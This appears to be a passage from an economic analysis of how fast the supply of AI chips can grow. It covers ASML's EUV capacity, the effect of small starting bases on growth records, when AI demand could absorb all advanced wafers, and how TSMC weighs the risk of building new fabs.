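It is harder to document suppliers' reluctance to expand before orders are firm. In 2022 ASML said it would add capacity while "preparing for cyclicality" and sharing the risks with others. Market Business News' *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026) notes that the company must commit resources long before delivery, while customers can still change their plans.

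Customers have since removed some of that risk. Sterling and Vifflin (2026) reported in the Reuters article *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* that nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through 2027 is already booked. Customers have placed many orders for 2028, and some want to order for 2029 and 2030. They can commit this early because their own customers have signed long-term contracts. In October, three months after announcing the two 30% increases, Fouquet said they would not meet demand and that ASML was looking for ways to add more capacity, especially from 2028.

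### Why the number of machines in use grows slowly

Chip production depends on all the EUV machines in fabs, not only on those that ASML delivered this year. The number in use grows at the rate

g = D / N − r

where D is the number of machines delivered in a year, N is the number in use at the start of it, and r is the share that chipmakers retire. About 95% of all the lithography systems that ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so r is close to zero.

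Suppose that fabs have 300 EUV machines and ASML delivers 50 a year. The number in use grows by about 17% in the first year, but by only 14% in the second and 12.5% in the third, because the same 50 machines are added to a larger stock. To double the stock in two years, ASML would have to triple deliveries to 150 a year.

The figure of 300 is an assumption, but it is probably close to the true number at the end of 2025. If output in 2021 and 2023 was similar to that in neighbouring years, ASML made about 270 machines from 2020 to 2025, on top of those it had made earlier.

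ASML's plan would increase the number of machines in fabs from 300 at the end of 2025 to about 560 at the end of 2028, or by 22% to 24% a year. The number would not double until 2029. If ASML then kept making 110 a year, fabs would have about 890 machines at the end of 2031, well above the 700 or so on which Europe 2031 bases its forecast. If ASML instead made 65 a year from 2026, fabs would have about 690.

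### More work from each machine

Chipmakers can also increase output by using faster machines. A 2023 ASML product roadmap lists 112 wafers an hour for the 3400B, an early production model, and 160 for the 3600D. The current 3800E processes 230, about twice as many as the 3400B. The next model, the 3800F, will process 260, but ASML will deliver only a few in 2027.

The table adds these speeds to the hypothetical stock of 300 machines. It assumes that machines in use at the end of 2025 average 170 wafers an hour, those added in 2026 and 2027 process 230, and those added in 2028 process 260.

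| End of year | Machines delivered | Machines in use | Growth in machines | Growth in wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 365 | 22% | 29% |
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 23% | 30% |
| 2028 | 110 | 560 | 24% | 33% |

Upgrading machines already in fabs would add to this growth without needing extra clean-room space. ASML's sales from servicing and upgrading machines reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, €400 million more than it had forecast, mainly because of upgrades. American war plants ran their machine tools for longer hours, but chipmakers have little room to do the same with their lithography machines.

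Chipmakers could also reduce the number of EUV exposures each wafer needs. Some layers are too fine for a low-NA machine to print in one exposure, so chipmakers split the pattern into two or three. The latest High-NA machine can print such a layer in one exposure at 175 wafers an hour. A low-NA machine that needs two exposures finishes 115 wafers an hour, so the High-NA machine is about 1.5 times as fast on that layer. It is 2.3 times as fast if the layer needs three exposures.

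High-NA machines will bring little relief before 2028. Intel already makes some processors with them, but Samsung plans to use them in volume production only from 2028 and TSMC from about 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). High-NA machines also need Zeiss mirrors, so building more of them may leave less capacity for low-NA machines. Chipmakers can instead print some layers with several DUV exposures, but this adds steps and lowers yields.

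The average wafer needs more and more EUV exposures. DRAM makers are using EUV for more layers in each new generation, partly to replace multiple DUV exposures. EUV capacity therefore has to grow faster than wafer output. Memory makers are also taking more of the new machines. ASML expects its system sales to them to rise more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for advanced logic.

### How many AI chips one machine supports

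The last way round the limit is to move machine time from phone and computer chips to AI chips. How far that can go depends on how much machine time an AI chip needs. A rough estimate for one 3800E starts with the exposures it makes in a year:

230 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 1/3 ≈ 670,000 exposures

The factor of one-third is a guess that allows for maintenance, waiting time and layers that need more light than the rated speed assumes. It gives a plausible total. With this factor, 300 machines rated at an average of 170 wafers an hour would make about 150 million exposures a year. By SEMI's figures, leading-edge fabs could process 12 million wafers a year at the end of 2025, which works out to about 13 exposures per wafer. The actual average would be lower because DRAM uses some of the exposures.

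The rest of the estimate assumes:

- 20 EUV exposures for each logic wafer, and 41 good processors from it
- two processors and 288 gigabytes of HBM in each AI chip
- 1,200 gigabytes of finished HBM from each DRAM wafer, which needs 5 exposures

The two processors then need 2 × 20 / 41, or about 1.0 exposures, and the memory needs 288 / 1,200 × 5, or 1.2. One machine could therefore support

670,000 / 2.2 ≈ 300,000 AI chips a year

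or about 700,000 if it printed only the processors. Memory uses more than half of the machine time in this estimate, so studies that count only logic wafers may understate AI's demand for EUV machines by about half.

At $30,000 each, the price *GATE* uses for the older H100, 300,000 chips would be worth $9 billion. ASML's third-quarter sales averaged about €240 million (roughly $280 million) per EUV machine, so the chips one machine supports each year are worth more than 30 times its price. AI companies could easily afford to pay more for machines. ASML has finished negotiating new prices with its main customers, but the new prices will not take full effect until 2028.

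Under the same assumptions, AI chips made in 2025 needed about 12% of the 150 million EUV exposures available. The 400,000 or so logic wafers that went into these chips needed about 8 million exposures, and the chips' memory needed about 10 million. Enverus puts the share at 20% to 25%, which could mean that machines make fewer exposures than assumed here or that AI chips need more.

On either figure, AI chipmakers can still take over more machine time. If the number of AI chips doubled every year while EUV capacity grew 30%, as in the table, AI's share of machine time would grow by a factor of 1.54 each year and reach 100% in three and a half to five years, by 2029 or 2030. After that, the number of AI chips could grow no faster than EUV capacity unless each chip needed fewer exposures.

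## How small starting points inflate growth records

A small industry can reach a high growth rate with little construction. TSMC is expected to add about 60,000 wafers a month of CoWoS packaging capacity in 2026, an increase of 86%. The world's 300 mm chipmakers are adding about ten times as many wafers a month, but they already have so much capacity that this is an increase of only 7%. Most industries on a list of record growth rates will therefore be ones that were small when the count began, and most of them could not have kept that pace once they were large.

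### The S-shaped curve

Many products follow the S-shaped logistic curve that Harrison fitted to war production, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, and levelling off near a ceiling. Its usual form is:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y is output in year t, L is the ceiling, t₀ is the year when output reaches half the ceiling, and k sets how steeply it rises. The growth rate at any moment is

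growth rate = k · (1 − y/L)

When output is tiny, y/L is almost zero and the growth rate is close to k. It falls steadily from then on, even while the industry is adding more each year than the year before. If k is 0.69, output doubles every year at the very beginning:

| Output as a share of the ceiling | Growth over the next year | Output added, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 1% |
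| 10% | 82% | 8% |
| 25% | 60% | 15% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 75% | 14% | 11% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% |

The industry adds the most capacity when it is between a quarter and a half of its final size, but its percentage growth is highest at the start, when it adds very little.

The ceiling can come from a lack of buyers or of some input. *Limits to growth* (Hansen, 2017) found that the curve fits both hydropower and nuclear power well. Hydropower levelled off when the remaining dam sites became too expensive. Growth can also slow without a ceiling. *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector* (Rypdal, 2018) also tested a power law, in which growth slows but never stops.

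A fitted curve can exaggerate the small-base effect further. Harrison's value of k for the United States was 1.80, which implies that output was growing sixfold a year at the start (e^1.80 ≈ 6), but American munitions output never grew more than 3.7-fold in a year. The sixfold rate applies to a moment when output was close to zero.

### How energy researchers handle small beginnings

Researchers who forecast wind and solar power face the same problem, because both grew very fast from almost nothing. One solution is to apply the high early growth rates only to technologies that are also at an early stage. *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) does this for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The world had about 0.6 gigawatts of them in 2021 and would need 6,000 to 8,000 times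 as much by 2050 to meet climate targets.

Odenweller and colleagues compared ordinary growth with emergency growth. For ordinary growth, they used installed wind and solar capacity from 1995 to 2010, when both grew fastest, and measured growth over every seven-year period. It averaged 39% a year worldwide and 50% in the European Union. For emergency growth, they fitted logistic curves to eleven unusually fast expansions, including American aircraft and Liberty ships in the Second World War, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail and smartphones. Growth averaged 126% a year.

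The 126% figure is a poor guide to peacetime growth. Only American war production exceeded 100% a year, apart from COVID-19 vaccinations, which Odenweller and colleagues excluded as an outlier. Every peacetime case was therefore slower than the average. Doubling every year is also unprecedented for energy technologies, according to Carbon Brief's *Can green hydrogen grow fast enough for 1.5C?*

Most of the eleven series also count a stock, the total accumulated so far, instead of yearly output. A stock grows faster than output when the count starts near zero. The running total of American aircraft built since the beginning of 1940 rose 4.2-fold in 1941, while yearly production rose 3.2-fold. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against treating stocks, yearly additions and market shares as interchangeable.

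To turn a growth rate into a forecast, Odenweller and colleagues let it shrink as capacity approaches a ceiling that itself rises each year:

C(next year) = C + b · C · (1 − C / Cmax)

C is capacity, b is the early growth rate and Cmax is the most capacity that buyers would want in that year. The results show that a high percentage growth rate adds little capacity at first. The European Union has a 0.2% chance of reaching its target of 100 gigawatts by 2030 at the ordinary rates and a 49% chance at the emergency rates.

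Another solution is to stop using percentages of the industry's own size. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, measured how many percentage points of a country's electricity supply wind or solar gained each year at the steepest part of the curve. The typical country peaked at 0.8 points a year for onshore wind and 0.6 for solar. They covered the 60 largest electricity markets and counted a technology as established once it supplied 1% of electricity, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*

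Country size mattered even with this measure. Ireland reached 2.6 points a year for wind and Chile 1.8 for solar, but large countries rarely exceeded 1.5 for wind or 1.1 for solar. Countries that started later did not grow faster, although they could buy cheaper and better equipment.

With this method, a pause in growth can look like the top of the curve. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, found that many countries went through several bursts of growth, often after a change in policy. They discard the erratic years before a technology takes off. They then estimate the steepest yearly gain, kL/4, rather than the ceiling, because kL/4 stays fairly stable while the ceiling estimate shifts with each new year of data.

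They tested how simpler methods would have done with data up to 2015:

| Share of world electricity in 2023 | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with constant percentage growth | 13% | 12% |
| Forecast with a logistic curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| Forecast by Jakhmola and colleagues | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual | 7% | 5.3% |

Forecasts that assumed constant percentage growth were too high by a factor of about two, as the small-base effect would suggest. The logistic forecast for solar was too low by more than a factor of three. Correcting for a small starting point can therefore go too far, and for solar that was the larger error.

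Energy researchers also disagree about how a technology grows after its early growth rate falls. Two researchers at Shell argued that a technology grows by a constant percentage until it matters to the energy system, then adds a constant amount each year. According to Shell's *Can renewable deployment be exponential* (2020), the climate researcher Glen Peters replied that older energy sources kept growing by a percentage, but a smaller one.

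### A common counting rule

A simple way to compare the earlier cases is to count growth only after output passes 10% of its later peak. Researchers often use a similar starting point when they time an S-curve from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Applying this threshold to the series in the earlier sections, with the same three-year minimum, gives the following rates.

| Industry | Fastest sustained growth per year, any starting point | Growth per year after passing a tenth of the peak |
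|---|---|---|
| US munitions | 172% (1940–1943) | 93% (1941–1944) |
| US shipbuilding | 125% (1940–1943) | 66% (1941–1944) |
| CoWoS packaging | 108% (2023–2026) | 75% (2024–2027, planned) |
| US aircraft | 99% (1940–1944) | 70% (1941–1944) |
| US aluminium | 65% (1940–1943) | 65% |
| Large display panels | 62% (2003–2006) | about 19% (2005–2017) |
| Solar wafer capacity | 58% (2020–2023) | 58% |
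| US metalworking | 48% (1940–1943) | 48% |
| Vehicle batteries | 48% (2020–2025) | 48% |

After the correction, munitions still rank first, but their growth rate falls by almost half. Shipbuilding drops from second place to fourth, level with aluminium. Aluminium, solar wafers and metalworking keep their rates because they were already large when their booms began. Metalworking had also started from the depressed output of the 1930s. Munitions grew 2.6 times as fast as aluminium before the correction and 1.4 times as fast after it.

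Displays fall from sixth place to last. In early 2005, the world's panel factories had only about a tenth of their 2022 capacity, so nearly all of the 2003 to 2006 boom came too early to count. The 19% growth rate is an average over twelve years, and growth was much faster just after 2005.

The display result shows a flaw in the rule. When an industry keeps growing for decades, its later peak is so high that its early boom doesn't count. Munitions output peaked after four years, so most of its boom counts. The rule also limits the growth rates it can produce, because output can grow at most tenfold between a tenth of the peak and the peak. The maximum is higher for shorter booms, at 115% a year over three years, 58% over five and 26% over ten.

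Raising the threshold from a tenth to a fifth removes munitions and CoWoS from the list, because neither then has three years of growth left to count. Aluminium stays at 65% and solar wafers at 57%, so these are the most reliable of the high rates.

For industries that are still growing, the rule also requires a guess about the future. CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023 was just above a tenth of the level forecast for the end of 2026, which gives a growth rate of 108% a year. It was below a tenth of the 2027 target, and using that target gives 75% a year. Battery sales in 2020 were about 14% of sales in 2025, and if sales grow 30% a year, 2020 will fall below the threshold by 2027. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, found that 16 energy technologies took 22 years on average to get through their early phase, but they accept that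 some of their measures also work only once a technology's history is complete.

### Whether AI chips have a small base

AI chips start from a large base in packaging and HBM, where they already use nearly all the supply, and from a much smaller one in advanced logic, where they used about 12% of wafers in 2025.

If the ceiling for AI is the whole supply of advanced logic wafers, AI's use passed a tenth of it in about 2025. Most of the growth since 2022, on which the faster forecasts rely, therefore happened below that level. If phone and computer makers will always keep half the wafers, the ceiling is half as high, and AI was already using about a quarter of it in 2025.

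### When AI runs out of wafers to take over

The time left depends on how much faster AI's use of wafers grows than the total. If AI has a share s of the wafers, its use grows at a rate a, and total capacity grows at a rate c, it uses every wafer after

n = ln(1/s) / ln((1 + a) / (1 + c)) years

If AI uses 12% of advanced wafers and its use doubles every year while total capacity grows 25% a year, its share rises 1.6-fold a year and reaches 100% in ln(1/0.12) / ln(1.6), or about 4.5 years. If capacity grows 14% a year, the share rises 1.75-fold a year and reaches 100% in about 3.8 years. Counting from the middle of 2025, AI would use every advanced wafer between spring 2029 and the end of that year. After that, its use can grow only as fast as total capacity, at 14% or 25% a year.

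Raising capacity growth from 14% to 25% would take an enormous investment and would postpone the limit by less than nine months. Faster capacity growth matters much more after the limit is reached, when it determines how fast AI chip production can grow.

The next table starts from the 3.4 million advanced wafers TSMC shipped in 2025 and assumes 25% growth. The last column uses Odenweller and colleagues' formula instead of steady doubling, with b set at 100% and Cmax at total wafer capacity.

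| Year | All advanced wafers, million | AI wafers if use doubles yearly, million | Left for other buyers, million | AI share | AI share if growth slows near the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 12% | 12% |
| 2026 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 19% | 18% |
| 2027 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 31% | 26% |
| 2028 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 49% | 37% |
| 2029 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 79% | 48% |
| 2030 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 0 | 100% | 58% |

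In the first two years, AI's use of wafers doubles, but new capacity covers the whole increase and other buyers still get more. Their supply starts to shrink in 2028 and falls by almost half in 2029. If capacity grows 14%, their supply starts to shrink in 2027 and falls by more than a third in 2028. Phone and computer makers would put up little resistance to AI companies at first, but a great deal in the last two years.

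The last years of steady doubling also look implausible by the measure that Cherp and colleagues use for electricity, because AI's share would have to rise by 30 percentage points between 2028 and 2029. War production's share of American national output rose by 15 points a year from 1941 to 1943, and Samsung expects HBM's share of the world's DRAM wafers to rise by about 10 points in 2027. Moving a wafer from one customer to another is easier than converting a car factory, so the wartime comparison may be too strict.

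If growth slows near the ceiling, AI's share of wafers has to rise by 10 to 11 percentage points a year at its steepest, about the same as for HBM. On that path, AI's wafer use grows 88% in 2026 and 52% in 2030, when it reaches about 6 million wafers, compared with 10 million on the other path. AI's share levels off at 75%, and its wafer use then grows 25% a year, the same rate as total capacity. The two paths are nearly the same in the early years, so the estimated 2026 share of 18% to 20% can't be used to tell which is right.

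### How much a small base is worth

A small base also lets AI chip production grow faster than total capacity for a while. AI companies can use wafers that would have gone into phones, which yield as many AI processors as wafers from a new fab, without waiting for construction. From 2025 to 2029, total wafers in the example grow 2.4-fold. AI's use grows 16-fold if it doubles every year, and almost tenfold if growth slows near the ceiling. A forecaster who dismissed recent growth in AI chips as a small-base effect and applied the growth of total capacity would badly underestimate how many AI chips the world could make in those years.

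The ceiling can also rise, for example if AI companies use older processes for some of their chips. Logistic forecasts from 2015 put the world's solar share far too low, which is a reason not to treat today's limit as permanent. But a higher ceiling delays the end of this growth by less than it seems. If AI could use twice as many wafers as the example allows, and demand doubled every year while capacity grew 25%, demand would take up the extra supply in about a year and a half.

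The wafers AI can still take over from other uses will help most if chipmakers build fabs in the meantime. At the pace Wei described, a fab ordered at the end of 2026 would reach full production about when AI runs out of wafers to take over, or up to two years later. To avoid a sudden slowdown, chipmakers would have to order fabs now, while AI uses about a fifth of their advanced wafers and other customers still get more wafers each year.

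## Whether AI demand is as secure as the demand behind past records

Chipmakers will order fabs that early only if they expect to fill them for years after they open, because a fab takes three to five years to reach full output and then needs several more years of steady sales to earn back its cost. During the war the American government took most of this risk away from arms makers, and public support reduced it for solar and battery makers. AI companies have signed large contracts, but nobody has promised to buy a new fab's output for its whole life.

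### How much capacity an owner will risk

Suppose a chipmaker is deciding whether to add one more unit of capacity, such as the equipment to process one extra wafer a month. It costs c to build. If there is enough demand to keep it busy, it earns a margin m over its life, which is the price of its wafers minus materials, wages and other running costs. If demand falls short, it earns nothing. The owner should keep building while the expected margin exceeds the cost, and stop at the capacity K where

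P(demand > K) = c / m

If a unit of capacity costs half the margin it would earn over its lifetime, the owner stops building when the chance of filling another unit falls to 50%, so it builds only enough to meet the median demand forecast.

In the next table, the chipmaker's median forecast of demand is 200,000 wafers a month, with a one in ten chance of less than 105,000 and the same chance of more than 380,000. The logarithm of demand follows a bell curve.

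| Cost as a share of lifetime margin | Capacity the owner builds, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 75% | 143,000 |
| 50% | 200,000 |
| 25% | 280,000 |
| 10% | 380,000 |

Now suppose a customer promises to pay an amount f for each unit that stands idle. The owner then stops at

P(demand > K) = (c − f) / (m − f)

If the cost is half the margin and the customer refunds half the cost of idle lines, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%, and the owner builds about 248,000. With a full refund, the threshold is zero because the owner can't lose by building, and the only limit is how much capacity the customer will guarantee.

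A rough estimate puts TSMC near the middle of the table. Epoch AI's wafer counts imply a price of about $20,000 for a 3- or 5-nanometre wafer. By the figures in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), about 60% of the company's 2025 revenue became cash from operations, so such a wafer earns a margin of about $12,000. Equipment that processes one wafer a month therefore earns about $144,000 a year. It costs about $360,000 to $440,000 to build, on the earlier estimate from TSMC's budget. That is 50% to 61% of the margin if TSMC counts on five years of full use, and 25% to 31% if it counts on ten. Interest costs and falling prices for older processes would raise both ratios.

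The rule assumes that the owner loses any order it can't fill. TSMC's customers have few alternative suppliers, so many of them will wait, and building too little costs TSMC less than the rule implies. Competition could raise that cost. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC did not want to leave business to others.

### What secured demand in the record cases

The first large orders for American weapons came from Britain and France. From March 1941 the Lend-Lease Act let the president supply allies without immediate payment, and the programme eventually delivered more than $48 billion of goods, Gropman notes. Many arms makers worked under cost-plus contracts, in which the government repaid their costs plus a fee, so they risked little by hiring workers or buying steel.

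Factories were a bigger risk, because nobody would need so many bombers after the war. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body founded in 1940, paid for new plants and leased them to the companies that ran them. It spent roughly $7 billion to $9 billion on about 2,300 projects. Companies that built their own plants received generous tax credits. Gropman cites an estimate that industrial profits rose 350% before tax and 120% after tax. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought that a capitalist country preparing for war had to "let business make money out of the process".

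In terms of the rule, the government had cut c to almost nothing for these companies. The military began reducing its orders in late 1943, but taxpayers bore most of the loss on idle plants.

Feed-in tariffs protected the buyers of solar panels rather than the factories that made them. A feed-in tariff guarantees the owner of a solar installation a fixed price for its electricity over many years. Germany introduced 20-year tariffs in 2000. In 2013 China set tariffs of 0.90 to 1.00 yuan per kilowatt-hour, also for 20 years. At 1 yuan, a one-megawatt installation that generated 1.3 million kilowatt-hours a year would earn 26 million yuan over the 20 years. Banks would lend against this income, so developers could afford panels, but no factory had a guaranteed customer.

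Governments could also withdraw the support from new projects. On 31 May 2018 China abruptly restricted subsidies, and its yearly solar installations fell from about 53 GW in 2017 to 30 GW in 2019. Solar wafer capacity grew fastest later, from 2020 to 2023, when panels were cheap enough to sell with little subsidy. Deployment targets still encouraged investment. In December 2020 China set a goal of at least 1,200 GW of wind and solar capacity by 2030, and it passed that goal in 2024.

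Battery makers benefited from government support for electric cars. In 2012 China set a target of 5 million electric and plug-in vehicles by 2020. National subsidies for buyers peaked at 60,000 yuan (about $10,000) per car. The government reduced them in steps and ended them after 2022, but battery sales kept growing.

| Expansion | What governments or customers secured | Who loses if the new factories stand idle |
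|---|---|---|
| US war plants | the cost of the plant and the orders | mostly the federal government |
| Solar panels | the price of electricity from installed panels | manufacturers, with help from local governments |
| Batteries | part of the price of each car, until 2022 | manufacturers |
| AI chips | purchases for a few years ahead | customers during the contract, chipmakers after it |

Solar and battery makers expanded by 40% to 50% a year over five years without guaranteed orders. They had rivals that would build if they did not, and solar companies could rely on provincial governments to keep them in business. The wartime cases are the only ones in which factory owners had almost nothing to lose.

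### What AI buyers have committed

Nvidia has made $390 billion of commitments to its suppliers, about six times TSMC's investment budget for 2026 but only about eleven months of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the latest rate. Most of the recently added commitments are memory contracts, and SK Hynix has already sold almost all its output up to 2029.

These contracts give memory makers good reason to expand now. They are less useful to a company deciding whether to build a new fab, because the fab would reach full production at about the time a contract ending in 2029 expires.

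Nvidia can honour its commitments only if its customers keep buying, and those customers depend partly on what AI companies earn. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. Its revenue was running at a little over $20 billion a year. Revenue had to grow almost ninefold to match the average yearly commitment, which takes just over three years if it doubles every year. Revenue has risen quickly since then, so the commitments look less extreme. Many such agreements also run in stages, so a developer with disappointing sales could probably build less, and its suppliers would bear part of the loss.

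The largest buyers, cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google, are less exposed to a fall in AI demand than smaller ones because they earn most of their money from other businesses. According to onvista's *TSMC trotz Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick* (2026), Gartner considers data-centre projects worth $3.5 trillion at risk of write-offs and expects 80% of the "neoclouds", companies that specialize in running AI data centres, to fail or be taken over in the coming years.

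### How TSMC has responded

In January, Wei said he was "very nervous" and that investing carelessly would be "a big disaster to TSMC". He had spent three or four months talking to customers and to all the big cloud companies. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances and found them "very rich". They also told him they had planned their power supplies five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. When an analyst asked how long the boom could last, Wei said he did not know whether the chip industry could have three, four or five good years in a row.

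In June, after TSMC's annual meeting, he called the year's growth in demand "insane" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). The company raised its investment budget a month later, and between January and October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from close to 30% to 44%.

| TSMC | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, January plan | 2026, October plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, US$ billion | 29.8 | 40.9 | 52–56 | 60–64 |
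| Revenue, US$ billion | 90.1 | 122.4 | about 159 | about 176 |
| Investment as a share of revenue | 33% | 33% | 34% | 35% |

TSMC has invested about a third of its revenue each year, so its spending has grown because its sales have. It has not yet committed a larger share of its revenue to the AI boom.

TSMC could have doubled its investment in the third quarter without borrowing, if toolmakers could have supplied the equipment. Its operations brought in NT$920 billion that quarter, and it invested NT$443 billion ($13.8 billion), down from $15.7 billion in the second quarter. It also held about $126 billion in cash and securities.

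TSMC's long-term forecasts are cautious as well. In January it expected its revenue to grow about 25% a year from 2024 to 2029, reaching $275 billion. If revenue grows as now expected in 2026, it would need to grow only 16% a year after that to meet the forecast. TSMC expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage each year, or nine- to tenfold over the five years. Wei admitted that TSMC tends to be conservative, but if it builds fabs for tenfold growth, it will not have the capacity to supply an AI industry that doubles its purchases every year, a 32-fold increase over the same period.

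TSMC has left itself room to scale back its investment in later years. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, but Wei said the schedule would depend on the market. The finance chief declined to give a three-year budget and said only that investment would be far above the $101 billion of the previous three years. According to 张, Goldman Sachs forecasts investment of $85 billion in 2027 and UBS forecasts $90 billion, while the average in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion. Even that average would be about 21% more than in 2026.

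By October TSMC had also sent teams to the United States to check progress on data centre construction and power supplies, and it reported good results. According to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026), TSMC's planning allows for power shortages, construction delays and too little memory or packaging, and by June builders had started only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026. Even after these allowances, TSMC estimates that demand exceeds what it can supply.

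Reports of the October call differ on whether supply will get tighter. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded. TSMC also said it was planning cautiously for 2027, which onvista contrasts with ASML's optimism, but that caution concerned phones and other consumer products.

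### What could cut orders

Chip orders could fall even if AI companies did not shrink. These companies buy chips to add to their existing stock, so orders depend on how fast the stock grows. Suppose the stock is 100 and grows 2.3-fold in a year, which takes purchases of 130. Another year at that pace would take purchases of 299. If buyers instead settle for 1.5-fold growth in the second year, they need only 115, which is 12% less than the year before and 62% less than chipmakers had been preparing for. This calculation ignores purchases to replace old chips, which would make the fall slightly smaller.

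Higher interest rates could cause such a slowdown by making data centres more expensive to finance, as could AI revenue growing too slowly to pay for them. Chip shares in Asia fell sharply on the day of TSMC's October results because of worries about interest rates, funding and calls to slow AI development. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the brokerage eToro, told AFP that chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers paced their spending, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

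A short pause in training new models would probably have little effect on chip demand, because developers also use their chips to serve customers, and a fab takes years to build. A law that limited the size of training runs, or an agreement among developers to grow more slowly for several years, would have a much larger effect. Chipmakers have no earlier case from which to estimate the odds of such a limit, so they have to plan for a wider range of demand.

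The present shortage gives chipmakers some protection against a fall in demand. If customers want 20% more wafers than TSMC can make, orders can fall 17% before any line stands idle. The protection is smaller if customers have ordered more than they need to get a larger share of the supply, as buyers often do in shortages. Visiting data center construction sites is one way for TSMC to check whether they have.

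### What a guarantee would cost

AI companies could remove much of this risk by guaranteeing the cost of new chip capacity. A second batch as large as the one JPMorgan expects TSMC to add in 2027 would cost about $42 billion to $51 billion. If buyers guaranteed the full cost and then never used the capacity, their loss would equal 10% to 12% of what they now spend on Nvidia's data-centre products in a year.

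Loans or ordinary prepayments would do less than a guarantee, because TSMC already has the cash and needs someone else to commit to paying for idle lines. Each buyer has a reason to leave the guarantee to the others, since a new fab would ease the shortage for all of them. A guarantee would not produce more EUV machines by 2027, but firm orders now would help ASML and its suppliers decide how much to expand for 2029 and 2030.

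TSMC's talks about Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk is planning with Tesla and SpaceX, could lead to something like the wartime arrangement in which private companies ran factories that the Defense Plant Corporation owned. TSMC's C.C. Wei said various forms of ownership were possible but that TSMC would have to run the plant. Musk wants Terafab to run its own facilities and begin volume production in the second half of 2028, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). The companies have not announced an agreement, and Tesla has cut its 2026 capital spending forecast from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion.
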